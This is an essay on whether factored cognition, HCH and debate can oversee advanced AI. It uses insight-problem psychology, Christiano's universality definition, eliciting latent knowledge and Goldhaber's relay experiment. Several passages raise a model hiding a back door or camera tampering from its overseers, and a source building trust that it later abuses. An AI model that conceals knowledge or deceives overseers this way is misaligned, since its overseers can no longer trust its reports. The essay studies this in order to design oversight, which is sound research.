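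The 8% figure is less damaging than it sounds. It counts only solved problems, and someone who gets badly stuck may not recover within four minutes, so it leaves out many of the cases in which an impasse would matter. Some students may also have started with a helpful representation and had nothing to overcome. Still, an impasse can't be a necessary step if so many people have an Aha without one.

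Salmon-Mordekovich and Leikin also found that the same abilities help with both types of problem. Scores on a standard test of abstract reasoning correlated .45 with success on insight problems and .42 with success on non-insight problems. Some students also counted aloud or tapped a pattern on a keyboard as they worked. Either task hurt performance on verbal non-insight problems, but neither had a clear effect on insight problems or on spatial non-insight problems, which included the Tower of Hanoi, the standard example of an analytic problem. The researchers suggest that the important difference is whether people already know a procedure or have to create one. They conclude that ordinary analysis produces most solutions to insight problems and that the special process exists but is rare.

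### Sudden shifts and steady pupils

Two recent experiments appear to favour the special-process side. In *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving*, Graf, Danek and colleagues (2023) tracked the eyes of 61 people as they worked on VI = VI + VI, a matchstick equation whose solution needs a second equals sign. People spend most of their time looking at the numerals. They wanted to know whether eventual solvers shift their attention to the plus sign gradually or all at once.

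An earlier analysis by the same group found a gradual change. Graf and colleagues argue that the usual statistics can make a sudden change look gradual, because they fit a smooth trend that spreads a jump over the periods before it. They instead used change-point analysis, which estimates when a trend breaks. Among the 34% who solved the problem within five minutes, attention to the plus sign jumped around the last tenth of the attempt.

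The jump is evidence against a slow build-up of attention, but search over representations would also produce a jump. A tenth of a five-minute attempt is 30 seconds, which is long enough for someone to have the idea and check it. Solvers have to look at the plus sign to work out the move, so their eye movements may reflect the solution itself.

After five minutes, the experimenters told the remaining participants that they could change the operators too. Those who then solved the problem shifted their attention to the plus sign gradually. There were only about seven of them, but *Hints and the Aha-Accuracy Effect in Insight Problem Solving* (Strickland, Wiley and Ohlsson, 2022) similarly reports that many people solved matchstick problems without an Aha when given a directly relevant hint, so a short hint can apparently turn an insight problem into an ordinary one.

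Macchi and colleagues looked for unconscious work more directly. In their puzzle, one box holds two white balls, another holds two black balls, and a third holds one of each. Every box has the wrong label. The solver has to work out what each box holds by drawing as few balls as possible. One ball is enough if it comes from the box labelled "one of each". That box must hold two balls of the same colour, so the ball drawn shows what is in it, and the solver can then work out the other two boxes because their labels are also wrong.

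Forty people worked on this for four minutes, and none solved it. They then did simple sums for eight minutes while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with mental effort. A control group of 42 did only the sums. When the first group returned to the puzzle, 11 solved it. During the sums, the pupils of these 11 had stayed about the same size, while everyone else's had shrunk as the task became routine. Macchi and colleagues infer that the solvers were still analysing the puzzle unconsciously.

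There are simpler explanations. The difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance (p = .048), and it depends on 11 people whom the researchers could identify only afterwards. The solvers did the sums about as well as the others, which Macchi and colleagues take as a sign that they weren't consciously thinking about the boxes, but single-digit sums are easy enough to allow stray thoughts. People who stay alert through eight minutes of arithmetic may also be more persistent with puzzles, and the second attempt had no time limit, so they could keep trying.

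### A verdict on the psychology

The business-as-usual side has the better case on how people solve insight problems overall. The same abilities help with insight problems and ordinary ones, many insight solutions involve no impasse, and people often still have a good deal of ordinary searching to do after they find a new representation. But supporters of this view haven't fully explained where new representations come from. Noticing invariants explains the chessboard case, but psychologists have no accepted general theory of how people choose among representations.

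Both sides can accept that people often fail because of how they represent a problem, that a new representation can make the rest easy, and that an Aha is an unreliable sign of how somebody reached the answer. Ormerod and Ross want researchers to study the feeling of insight separately from the process of discovery, which would remove much of the confusion. The remaining dispute is whether the change of representation happens unconsciously and through its own mechanism. None of the experiments settles that, but factored oversight depends more on whether people can guide the change deliberately.

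The evidence also shows that whether a problem resists decomposition depends on how the solver represents it. In *When the solution is on the doorstep*, Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019) gave the chessboard puzzle to chess players, who routinely think about the colours of squares. The players solved it more often than other people and reported a weaker Aha. On a coin puzzle where chess knowledge is no help, the two groups did about equally well. Wording matters too. In earlier research on the three boxes, 15% of people solved the original version, but 60% solved one that drew attention to the labels.

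McCarthy's *Creative Solutions to Problems* (1999) makes the same point about solutions. He calls a solution creative if it uses concepts that appear in neither the problem statement nor the general knowledge surrounding it, and his example is the chessboard. By this definition, the colouring argument stops being creative once the question mentions colour, even though the proof is the same. A claim that some research question can't be split therefore needs to specify who is splitting it and in what terms.

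### Delegating the search

If reframing is a kind of search, an overseer could in principle divide it among workers. One worker would list possible representations, others would each try one, and someone would decide which deserved more effort. This needs a source of candidates and a way to tell which are promising.

The chessboard is favourable on the second count, because a worker who is thinking about colour will probably finish within minutes. The nine-dot puzzle is much less favourable, since only about a fifth of people who knew they had to leave the square solved it. An overseer who gave that idea to one worker would usually see it fail and might discard it. If each worker has an independent one-in-five chance, the probability that ten workers all fail is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. Trying 50 ideas with ten workers each takes 500 workers, which is not unusual for an HCH tree. Repetition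 can make up for a weak sign that an idea is promising, provided that the right idea is on the list and someone recognises a success.

Getting the right idea onto the list is harder. Kaplan and Simon's work suggests one instruction that requires no knowledge of the answer, which is to compare the failed attempts and write down what they have in common. On the chessboard, a worker could then notice that the leftover squares are never adjacent, as long as that one worker sees many attempts. For the coin stamped "544 B.C.", there are no failed attempts to compare, and a more specific instruction would give away the answer, as with the matchsticks.

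## The case that decomposition reaches far enough

Defenders of factored oversight can accept that one worker with fifteen minutes probably won't think of the chessboard's colours. Their claim is about what an enormous number of such workers could do together, and what a model could learn from them.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can do almost any intellectual task by splitting it repeatedly until each piece takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of the whole. Ought (2018) treats it as two open questions. The first is whether many short contributions can match, on essentially all important tasks, what one person achieves by working for a long time. The second is whether, with a large enough budget, they can beat every other systematic way of solving problems.

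Ought points out that workers who follow simple rules and pass each other notes can carry out any computer program, so computer science doesn't rule out that decomposition reaches far enough. If the workers fail at a task, it is because they couldn't come up with the right program in short steps.

Christiano and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy. A team of ten that does 10% better is enough, since gains of 10% a round multiply to a factor of about 117 after 50 rounds. But the gain has to recur. If it halved every round, the total improvement would never reach 22%.

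In his replies to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, included in Yudkowsky's critique *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), Christiano also accepts that the method can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He expects that to be enough, because he thinks even people who each have little time will eventually converge on good enough answers.

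### Eighty-three years of thought

Suppose each worker can ask ten subquestions and the tree goes six levels down. It then has $10^6$ workers at the bottom. If each of them thinks for ten minutes, their total is

$$10^6 \times 10 \text{ minutes} \approx 167{,}000 \text{ hours} \approx 83 \text{ years}$$

at 2,000 working hours a year. The 111,111 workers higher up add another nine years, and a seventh level would multiply the total by about ten. If all the subquestions can go out at once, the answer comes back in 70 minutes, because the longest chain from top to bottom has only seven workers.

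The chemical engineering student spent 18 hours on the chessboard puzzle without solving it, about as much time as the 111 workers in a two-level tree have in total (18.5 hours). The larger tree has thousands of times more. But the student didn't fail for lack of time, so the extra time helps only if some workers spend it on something other than placing dominoes.

Answering a single question by decomposition could take a million people, which is impractical. Iterated amplification avoids this by training a fast model on each team's answers, a step called distillation. Each round adds a level to the tree that the model imitates, while the number of model copies in use stays small. However, Ought expects that some domains will be hard to distill efficiently.

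### Knowing what the model knows

Oversight needs more than good answers to hard questions. A model may know something that its overseers don't, such as that a computer design it has proposed contains a back door. Christiano gives the name "ascription universality" to the property that would prevent this, in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). Roughly, the overseeing system should know whatever the overseen model knows. The definition has three parts:

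1. Work out what each system believes. For the overseeing system $A$, ask it and take its answers at face value. For the overseen computation $C$, which may not answer questions at all, use any reasonable method. A chess program's moves, for example, may imply that it treats a certain line of play as a win for Black.
2. Compare the two sets of beliefs from the standpoint of some observer. Write $\mathbb{E}^A[X]$ and $\mathbb{E}^C[X]$ for the values that the two systems expect a quantity $X$ to take, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the observer's own expectation. $A$ dominates $C$ if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs,
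$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^A, \mathbb{E}^C)] = \mathbb{E}[\,\mathbb{E}^A[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^A, \mathbb{E}^C)].$$
3. Require this for every computation $C$ and every reasonable way of working out what $C$ believes. $A$ may use more computing power for a more complex $C$, ideally only slightly more than $C$ itself.

The equation means that an observer who knows $A$'s estimate learns nothing more from $C$'s. If $A$ puts the chance of a back door at 2% and $C$'s beliefs imply 90%, the observer should still expect about 2%.

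This is a demanding standard, since the overseers can't ignore a method just because they don't understand it. Suppose $C$ searches through simple programs until it finds one that labels photographs correctly. The program's record is a reason to trust it on a new photograph, so $A$ has to know whatever the program has detected in that photograph.

Universality also requires the overseers to reframe what a model knows. Christiano imagines a model that predicts events in a room by simulating every atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, but only as positions of atoms. The overseers have to find a "bridging" hypothesis that connects the atoms to facts about people. Christiano hopes this won't be much harder than finding the physical model, since a model that explains what people do must already encode part of the connection. He worries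 more about opaque computations that "just work", because there may be no argument for them that a person could follow.

The problem was still open two years later. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine, and the model may contain information about the tampering that its predicted pictures don't show.

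### Asking for a new description

The most direct reply to insight problems is that "How else could this be described?" is itself a subquestion. Ought proposes that a worker first ask one helper what approach to take to a problem, then ask a second helper to carry it out. A bigger budget for the first question could change the approach completely. The worker can also ask how to look for approaches, and give that question a bigger budget. Christiano and colleagues likewise expect that a sophisticated model could take over finding useful subquestions.

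This reply assumes that people can also split up the choice of a representation. Some worker still has to think of colour, but moving the question up a level may make that more manageable, because general prompts such as "What do the failed attempts have in common?" work on many problems, and a team can collect the useful ones.

The psychological evidence for this is thin. Pittsburgh students who were told to try another way of seeing the problem did no better on insight problems. But each student worked alone with a vague hint and a few minutes, while a tree could assign thousands of workers to the same question.

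### Learning the leap

Distillation is another way around the difficulty. Christiano and colleagues point out that the trained model learns only from the team's questions and answers, so it doesn't have to work the way the team did and may learn rules of thumb that treat a problem as a whole. They consider this important because splitting up an interesting problem can be much less efficient than considering it all at once.

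Their experiments give some support. Following the hand-written decompositions directly would have been inefficient on all five tasks, but the model learned to answer quickly. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program that split up the problems, whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

A model might similarly learn to notice the colours on a chessboard, as chess players do, even if no worker can explain how to do it. This assumes that the team can first find the right answers, however slowly. If the team always reports that it has found no way to cover the board and can't say why, a model trained on its answers learns to report the same thing. The model might still apply an idea from puzzles that the team did solve, but nobody would have checked the model's reasoning.

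That would weaken one of the scheme's main attractions. Ought later distinguished process-based systems, in which people supervise each step of the reasoning, from outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the result. A model that goes straight to an answer is closer to an outcome-based system. Developers would then need some other way to find out what it is doing. In a 2018 talk, Ought suggested interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models.

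### Trying many frames

A large enough tree might not need a clever way to choose representations, because its workers could try many and discard the failures. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doesn't expect the reasoning of a billion or more workers to look like one person's, and thinks something close to brute force becomes much more feasible at that scale. Ought also accepts computations that use a lot of resources, provided that each step is sound and a model can eventually approximate the result.

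A puzzle that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan once solved shows what trial and error can and can't do. Alex Zhu retells it in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019). A street has $n$ houses, numbered in order from 1, and there are at least 50 of them but no more than 500. One house, number $x$, has a special position: all the lower house numbers add up to the same total as all the higher ones. The task is to find both numbers. The condition is

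$$\frac{x(x-1)}{2} = \frac{n(n+1)}{2} - \frac{x(x+1)}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad x^2 = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

A team of 451 workers could each test one value of $n$, and the worker with $n = 288$ would find that $x = 204$. Ramanujan instead gave a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved all puzzles of this kind. He said he knew immediately that the answer was a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one. The 451 workers would answer the question as asked without discovering the general solution.

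Brute force therefore works only if the right representation is among the candidates, a worker can recognise a success, and distillation can preserve the result of the search. That last condition won't always be met. Suppose a cipher has a secret key of 100 binary digits. A tree could find the key by checking whether any key that starts with 0 works, whether any that starts with 1 works, and so on down through 100 levels. A model that imitated this tree perfectly would produce the key almost immediately, but a good cipher allows no such shortcut. Distillation can compress a search only if the search has regularities to learn. The search for representations may well have some, since counting by colour solves many tiling puzzles besides Black's.

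### Checking instead of finding

The last reply is that overseers may not have to discover anything, because if a strong AI finds the reframing, they only have to evaluate it. Debate relies on this, and so does Ought's later work on factored evaluation. For debate to work in principle, a tree of arguments for the right answer has to exist, with endpoints that the judge can check, whereas HCH has to find that tree as well.

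The case for decomposition assumes that a reframing becomes easy to check once somebody states it, and that overseers can see what is wrong with it without an insight of their own. Even Zhu, a sceptic, agrees with part of this. Zhu doubts that explicit verbal reasoning could reproduce the intuitions behind Ramanujan's nearly 3,900 results, but accepts that it is enough to verify them. Mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them.

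This reply is hard to reconcile with universality. A theorem-proving AI that thought like Ramanujan would have hunches about which statements are true, and the overseers would have to know whatever those hunches captured. One response to Zhu is that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the AI to find out why it works, and the computation this requires could grow faster than any polynomial in the AI's computing budget. Another commenter suggests a weaker standard, under which overseers reject any computation they can't understand within a set budget. That would be safer but would also reject good ideas that are hard to explain.

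### Why bureaucracies may be a poor guide

Critics often compare a tree of delegated work to a bureaucracy. Shah gives several reasons not to rely on the comparison:

- People in a bureaucracy often don't share its goals. Copies of one model would share a goal, and even copies with human desires would have less office politics because they are identical.
- A human organisation has to teach its procedures to every new member. Developers could work out an elaborate protocol for one model once, and every copy would know it.
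- After 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each, the model approximates an organisation of $2^{100}$ agents, or about $10^{30}$. No human organisation comes close, and one that large could use very different strategies.
- Outsiders impose rules on large organisations that small teams can ignore, and Shah presumes that this wouldn't happen to a tree of models.

Christiano and colleagues add that the copies can work one after another, so a task that people can't do in parallel may still suit the copies.

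The point about protocols seems the strongest, because human teams rarely get to practise a procedure thoroughly before using it. The point about size is weaker than it looks, because Shah expects the approximation to be fairly poor and agrees that size helps only if larger teams keep outperforming smaller ones.

Identical copies also have a drawback on insight problems, because they may all get stuck in the same place. Repeating an attempt helps less when the workers' chances of success are correlated, and if they all succeed or fail together, ten workers do no better than one. Developers could vary the instructions or use different models, but they would then lose some of the advantages of identical workers.

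### What the defenders should expect to see

Yudkowsky asked Christiano how workers who last only one day could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus. In a day, the workers can learn algebra but not calculus. Christiano suggested experiments on simple tasks about which their intuitions differed. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the AI of 2018, but he thought a factored system could do things that seemed to him even harder.

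Ought chose its test problems to be hard to decompose. One type is a puzzle that someone gives up on at night and solves in the shower the next morning. Another is a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook, which people usually solve after spending weeks learning the concepts. A third is judging whether a politician's statement is true, which people often do with rules of thumb they can't put into words. If the hypothesis is right, teams of people who each work for fifteen minutes should eventually match individuals on all of these.

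A failure by a small team would not refute it. Shah doesn't expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises without extra tricks, such as reusing earlier answers or automating some of the work. This makes the position difficult to test cheaply, but it still has consequences that experiments can check:

- Results should keep improving as the tree grows, including on problems that need a reframing. A plateau on those problems alone would count heavily against the hypothesis.
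- Spending more on the question of what approach to take should produce different approaches, and some of them should work where the obvious one fails.
- Workers who could not have found a reframing should be able to tell a good one from a bad one, even when each sees only part of the argument.
- When researchers already know what a model has learned, an overseeing team that doesn't know should be able to find it out.

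## The case that some problems cannot be split

Critics of factored oversight doubt that answers will keep improving as the tree of workers grows. Some object that workers may fail to coordinate, so that they collectively know enough to solve a problem but can't bring that knowledge together. Others object that a problem may need reframing, because no worker has a description of it that would lead to a solution. Better communication might fix a coordination failure, but thousands of workers who communicate perfectly can still all treat the mutilated chessboard problem as a matter of filling an area, and miss that the solution depends on the colors of the squares.

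### Groups that share a goal

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth made the bluntest objection about coordination. He called it a rant and warned that it conveyed his intuitions, not his considered view. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and said that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people knows that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work.

Defenders such as Shah answer that copies of one model would have less office politics. Wentworth replies that most bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help. He has worked at startups where about 20 people broadly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems. He also expects models that imitate people to inherit their habits, such as unintentionally playing down evidence against their own answers and looking for somebody else's mistake when a prediction fails.

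Wei Dai, who also writes about alignment, objected that in economists' models, most inefficiency in organisations comes from people's differing interests, and much of it would disappear if everyone wanted the same thing. Wentworth answered that people with a common goal still have to find out how much their requests burden one another. Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating what they could do. They then agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, which saved most of the negotiating.

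The example supports Wentworth's point that shared goals aren't enough, but it also shows that a good procedure can solve a coordination problem. Wentworth accepts that developers could design a more elaborate procedure for copies of one model than any human organisation could manage. He agrees that assembly lines and competitive markets split work well, and he is more hopeful about mathematics than about the real world. He also thinks a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he does alone.

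How quickly the benefit of extra workers runs out remains in dispute. One programmer in the discussion guessed from experience that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so that 100 people do the work of ten. This would support Christiano's case, because doubling the team would always multiply its speed by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and amplification needs only a recurring gain. Wentworth's objection therefore requires that a team's speed level off or fall as it grows, not just that larger teams be less efficient. He does think that bureaucracies get worse as they grow. He also points out that a large team's success is evidence for decomposition only if no member did a large share of the thinking.

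### Messages that spread because they persuade

Wentworth also objects that a tree of workers can select for persuasive errors even if every worker is honest. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores the assigned question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is compelling, the next worker up passes it on. A worker who receives several such messages passes on the most compelling one, whether or not it is true.

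The effect can be large. Suppose a tree has six levels below the top, with a million workers on the lowest, and one in 10,000 of these workers produces an alarming falsehood. Each of the resulting 100 falsehoods affects the final answer only if all six workers above it accept it. If each accepts it with a probability of 10%, the chance that any of the 100 gets through is about one in 10,000. If the probability is 90%, about 53 get through.

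One defence is to put the same question to several workers and ignore claims that only one of them makes. This removes accidental errors, but not errors that many workers would make or that would convince the workers comparing the answers. Experiments are a better defence, because they can show that a persuasive prediction is wrong. Wentworth says he would be much more optimistic about a tree that could run experiments. Christiano lists this kind of selection among the dangers of his scheme and believes there are plausible remedies. Shah thinks it could become a major problem, but sees no good real-world evidence that it makes teams useless.

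This coordination problem could also cause a worker's reframing to be lost. A correct but unfamiliar description of a problem must be accepted by the same six people, who each have a few minutes to consider it. If each has an even chance of accepting it, it reaches the top less than 2% of the time.

### Is one unsplittable problem enough?

Wentworth accepts that people can split many problems. But he argues that aligning AI by decomposition requires splitting every subproblem, at every level, so one subproblem that people can't split without missing something crucial is enough to ruin the result. If a project has 1,000 subproblems and people have an independent 99.9% chance of being able to split each one, the chance that they can split them all is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

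This argument holds for a project that must solve every subproblem by the same method, but not for a scheme that may decline questions. If an overseer can't break an AI's proposal into parts that people can judge, the overseer can reject it. This loses only the value of that proposal and doesn't affect the overseer's verdicts on others.

But declining works only if the overseer knows when to decline, and nobody rejects a proposal because of a consideration they have overlooked. An undetected mistake may still be tolerable in what Christiano calls a low-stakes situation. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes cites a definition of this as a situation where no handful of decisions matters much. For example, one bad verdict on a routine piece of code would matter little. But if people can't split a certain type of problem, they may make the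 same mistake whenever it comes up, and then the number of bad decisions isn't small. Wentworth's argument applies in full in a high-stakes situation, where a single approved action could do irreversible harm.

### The laser and the algorithm

Byrnes draws on his own experience of engineering teams. He agrees that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any of them could alone, but says this works only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with heavily overlapping knowledge. He thinks replacing them with 100 people who each spend a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

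Byrnes's reason is that abstractions leak. An abstraction is a simplified description that lets people use a part without knowing its details, and it leaks when one of those details turns out to matter. Byrnes sketched algorithms, read specifications for lasers and programmable chips, and asked what users needed, although he wasn't the best person for any of these jobs. The best solution to a problem with the laser was sometimes a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip sometimes went away when somebody realised the team had misunderstood the users' requirements.

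These cases involve both coordination and reframing. The laser specialist may not know enough about the algorithm, which is a communication gap. But dividing the project into laser, algorithm and chip is also a way of representing the problem, and "How do we improve the laser?" is the wrong question. The specialist could report that the laser will be very expensive, and a coordinator could then ask whether the rest of the design might change. That works when the specialist is visibly stuck. But if the specialist finds a mediocre laser that just meets the specification, they will report that the task is complete, and nobody will have a reason to look at the algorithm.

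Byrnes thinks that understanding depends on many pieces of knowledge, each of which comes to mind when it becomes relevant. A programmer can rely on the rule that Python code runs the same way on Windows and on a Mac, even though the rule has exceptions, because a line containing a file path brings one exception to mind and a call to a system library brings up another. He compares this to a meeting where someone sits quietly until a colleague suggests an idea, then says they tried it last week and it failed. In factored cognition, that person would have delivered a report and left before the colleague spoke.

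Some versions of HCH allow a worker to contact the same helper again or refer other workers to that helper, but the helper contributes again only if a worker thinks to ask. A closer imitation of having a person in the room would send every message to a fixed set of watchers, each looking for one kind of problem. With a million messages and a thousand watchers, that takes a billion checks, which may be practical if the watchers are models that need little compute. This would work well for kinds of problems that somebody has already encountered, but no watcher would be looking for a new kind.

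Byrnes calls himself cautiously pessimistic about factored cognition but doesn't say that people should stop working on it. He has speculated that much of his disagreement with its proponents comes down to the difference between "probably won't succeed" and "shouldn't bother trying".

### Understanding that no worker has

Yudkowsky's 2018 objections to Christiano concern whether workers' good intentions carry over to the whole tree of subtasks. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks no Chinese but produces fluent replies by following written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. Yudkowsky points out that this man couldn't use the replies to order the food he likes. Similarly, he argues, kind and careful workers who carry out an enormous computation can't direct it towards good ends if none of them understands what it is doing.

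Yudkowsky thinks that if a task is hard enough, people who each spend only one day on it can't avoid mechanically following steps that their own values don't influence. In his example, such workers might invent Hessian-free optimisation by running a program that amounts to a more powerful AI.

Christiano replied that he had never assumed that a system made of well-meaning parts must itself be well-meaning. He thinks systems go wrong because something in them optimises for the wrong goal, and he aims to add capability without adding such optimisation. He agreed that well-meaning workers could start a harmful optimiser, and that this would leave the original problem unsolved. Both of them therefore see the question as one about decomposition. The scheme is safe only if people can split the work into steps whose purpose they understand, not just steps they can carry out.

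Another of Yudkowsky's arguments is more closely related to reframing. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, improved by searching ahead from a position and training a network to predict what the search would find. The improved network then made the next search better. This process kept improving AlphaGo's play because the rules of Go determine who has won. Suppose instead that a network's moves get somewhat better the longer it runs, and that developers train a second network to produce immediately what the first would eventually produce. Without a score from outside, the second network can only reach whatever conclusion the first would have reached.

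Amplified human judgement usually has no external score to check it against either, so Christiano's hope that people will converge on good enough answers is doubtful for problems that need reframing. Someone who never questions their first representation of a problem may converge on the belief that it is intractable, however long they think about it.

Yudkowsky also doubted that developers could build models that imitate people well enough to be sensible and decent inside a strange bureaucracy, unless those models were already dangerously powerful. This objection is now much weaker, because language models do useful work even though they imitate people imperfectly. In an exchange about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, someone defending Yudkowsky's side said the remaining doubt was whether a group of harmless reasoners could divide up the thinking needed for an insight into a hard mathematical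 problem without the group itself becoming dangerous.

### Answers without steps

Ramanujan is the critics' favourite example of thinking that doesn't seem to have parts. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* describes how he went from a puzzle about house numbers to a continued fraction. If that step contains no smaller steps, a team cannot divide it.

The mathematics shows what the step had to cover. The puzzle requires $x^2 = n(n+1)/2$, where $n$ is the number of houses and $x$ is the special one. Multiplying by 8 and rearranging gives

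$$(2n+1)^2 - 2(2x)^2 = 1.$$

If $p = 2n+1$ and $q = 2x$, then $p^2 - 2q^2 = 1$, so $p/q$ is very close to $\sqrt{2}$. Mathematicians have known for centuries that solutions to this kind of equation come from the continued fraction

$$\sqrt{2} = 1 + \cfrac{1}{2 + \cfrac{1}{2 + \cdots}}$$

Cutting the continued fraction off at successive points gives 1/1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the equation. The fraction 99/70 gives a street of 49 houses, just below the puzzle's minimum of 50. The fraction 577/408 gives 288 houses, with the special one at number 204.

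So the answer has steps that a person can state, and someone trained in number theory may recognise the equation at once. One commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* similarly argues that Ramanujan's thinking wasn't wholly different from that of other brilliant mathematicians, so a system that could imitate today's best mathematicians should be able to imitate him too.

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, goes further and denies that intuition is a special kind of thinking. He thinks people credit intuition when they can't explain a result afterwards. Nobody can observe how their brain works out where a ball will land, or how it produces 40 when they see 8 × 5. Harth calls an operation like these a primitive, meaning that the person experiences it as a single step, and Ramanujan had some very powerful primitives.

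This makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but a team still can't split a primitive into smaller steps. People acquire primitives through talent and long experience, while a worker in a tree has only minutes or hours. Developers could start with an expert, but Harth thinks the tree couldn't then add much to the expert's skills. Distillation might add more, since a trained model can learn from far more examples than a person can, but then nobody may be able to explain what the model has learned.

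Even when overseers can't explain an intuition, they can test it by comparing its predictions with later results. A long record of correct hunches is good evidence for the next one, unless the source is giving correct answers to win trust that it will later abuse. This possibility hardly matters when the source is a dead mathematician, but whether an AI is doing this is one of the things that overseers most need to find out.

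### The step that stays whole

Harth observes that every scheme leaves one step to a person working alone. In debate, the judge has to assess the final statement, and in HCH, each worker has to answer a question using the answers to easier ones. How hard a question the tree can answer depends on how much harder that step becomes as the questions get harder. If the step soon becomes more than a person can do in the time allowed, the tree can't answer harder questions, even with perfect helpers.

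A person thinking for a century would also break problems into subquestions, so Harth asks what that person could do that a tree couldn't. He answers that understanding a problem leads to better questions about it. Someone who needs a microphone for a video call might consider various ways of getting one, remember that their phone has one, and then ask whether the call could run on the phone. That last question slightly reframes the problem, and it came from working on how to get a microphone.

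He puts this into a simple model. If each answer adds a fraction $c$ of the progress made so far, then starting from 1, progress after $t$ answers is

$$f(t) = (1+c)^t.$$

Suppose that $c = 0.1$, so each answer increases progress by 10%, and that a worker with one hour can use 60 answers. The worker's progress then grows by a factor of about 304. A lone thinker who spends five seconds on each question gains a thousandth as much from it, and so needs about 57,000 questions, or 80 hours, to catch up. The lone thinker can then continue past the point where the worker ran out of time.

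The model isn't realistic over long periods, because it implies that a working year would multiply the lone thinker's progress by about $10^{62}$. It also leaves out the possibility that a worker can write down what they have learned, ask a helper to continue from the notes, and pass the improved notes to the next helper. If every worker in a six-level tree does this ten times, the million workers at the bottom act one after another, like a single thinker who is replaced every ten minutes. This also answers the objection that some computations are hard to speed up by working in parallel.

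The remedy works only as well as the notes. Harth separately objects that workers must put everything they pass on into text, which others must then turn back into understanding. A skill that takes hundreds of examples to learn won't fit into a few pages. A helper may also discover something more important than the assigned question and leave it out of the answer. Harth believes his idea of an idealised debate, which became central to his essays, began as a footnote.

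Asking "How should I think about this?" doesn't remove the difficulty, because a good answer depends on everything the worker has found out so far. Harth thinks finding the perfect question is about as hard as solving the problem. When he gets stuck, he looks for another angle rather than the answer to a subproblem. Being stuck in this way is very close to what psychologists mean by an impasse. But a tree of questions can work without perfect ones, and a rule of thumb such as comparing failed attempts sometimes produces a question that is good enough.

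Harth gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to demonstrate a team solving the hardest exercise in a textbook if each member had at most 30 minutes and didn't know the material. Before writing his essays, he would have said 50 to 60%. He was much more hopeful about debate, and gave it roughly an 80% chance of not failing for fundamental reasons. That estimate was high partly because practical problems might stop debate first. He regards debate as HCH with a source of ready-made decompositions. The judge still can't learn many new skills during a debate, but Harth thinks following an argument takes a much more limited set of skills than finding one.

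## Whether people and models make progress when each sees only a part

A worker who runs out of time can leave notes for the next one, and a long enough chain of such workers might think as well as one person who never has to stop. Harth's model of the lone thinker leaves out this remedy, which a group of programmers tried in 2018.

### Ten minutes at a time

Ben Goldhaber ran the experiment from September to November of that year, with help from the researcher Owain Evans and the team at Ought. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematics and programming. The first player read the problem and spent ten minutes writing notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a new player, who had seen none of this, took over for ten minutes, and so on until somebody computed the right answer.

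The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours trying to count the numbers that use every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. Their program tracked which digits a number had used so far, but one line wrongly recorded the first digit as unused, and the error was still there when the last player finished. Correcting it would have taken seconds, but finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and each player's ten minutes wasn't enough for that.

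Only four of the 40 problems were solved, but most of the chains were short. The 48 hours came to 288 turns, or about seven turns and 72 minutes per problem, and 15 of the problems had five players or fewer. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so the average problem got about as much time as one person would have needed without handovers. One problem counted as unsolved ended with an answer that was off by a hundred-millionth.

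Goldhaber and Evans thought that a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient than one person, but they hadn't compared the two rigorously, and players might improve with practice. Goldhaber later said that the experiment hadn't been very informative about factored cognition, because any of the choice of problems, the teams and the software could explain the failures.

Critics repeat a harsher account. Wentworth heard from a participant that the shared document was mostly useless and progress rarely accumulated. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn. (He remembered the turns as about five minutes long, but wasn't sure.) Wentworth concluded that people had utterly failed to split the problems.

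This may well describe some of the chains. Shah had guessed something similar before anyone played, that the fifth player might simply work out the answer and ignore the first four. He also thought that turns of 30 minutes would have gone much better. But on at least one problem, the players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. Another participant remembers sometimes opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. They remember making the most progress when an earlier player had left a job they could do without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

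The relay therefore tested note-taking at least as much as decomposition. Every player could read the original problem, unlike most workers in an HCH tree. Some players realised the notes were the bottleneck and used their turns to tidy them and list the next steps.

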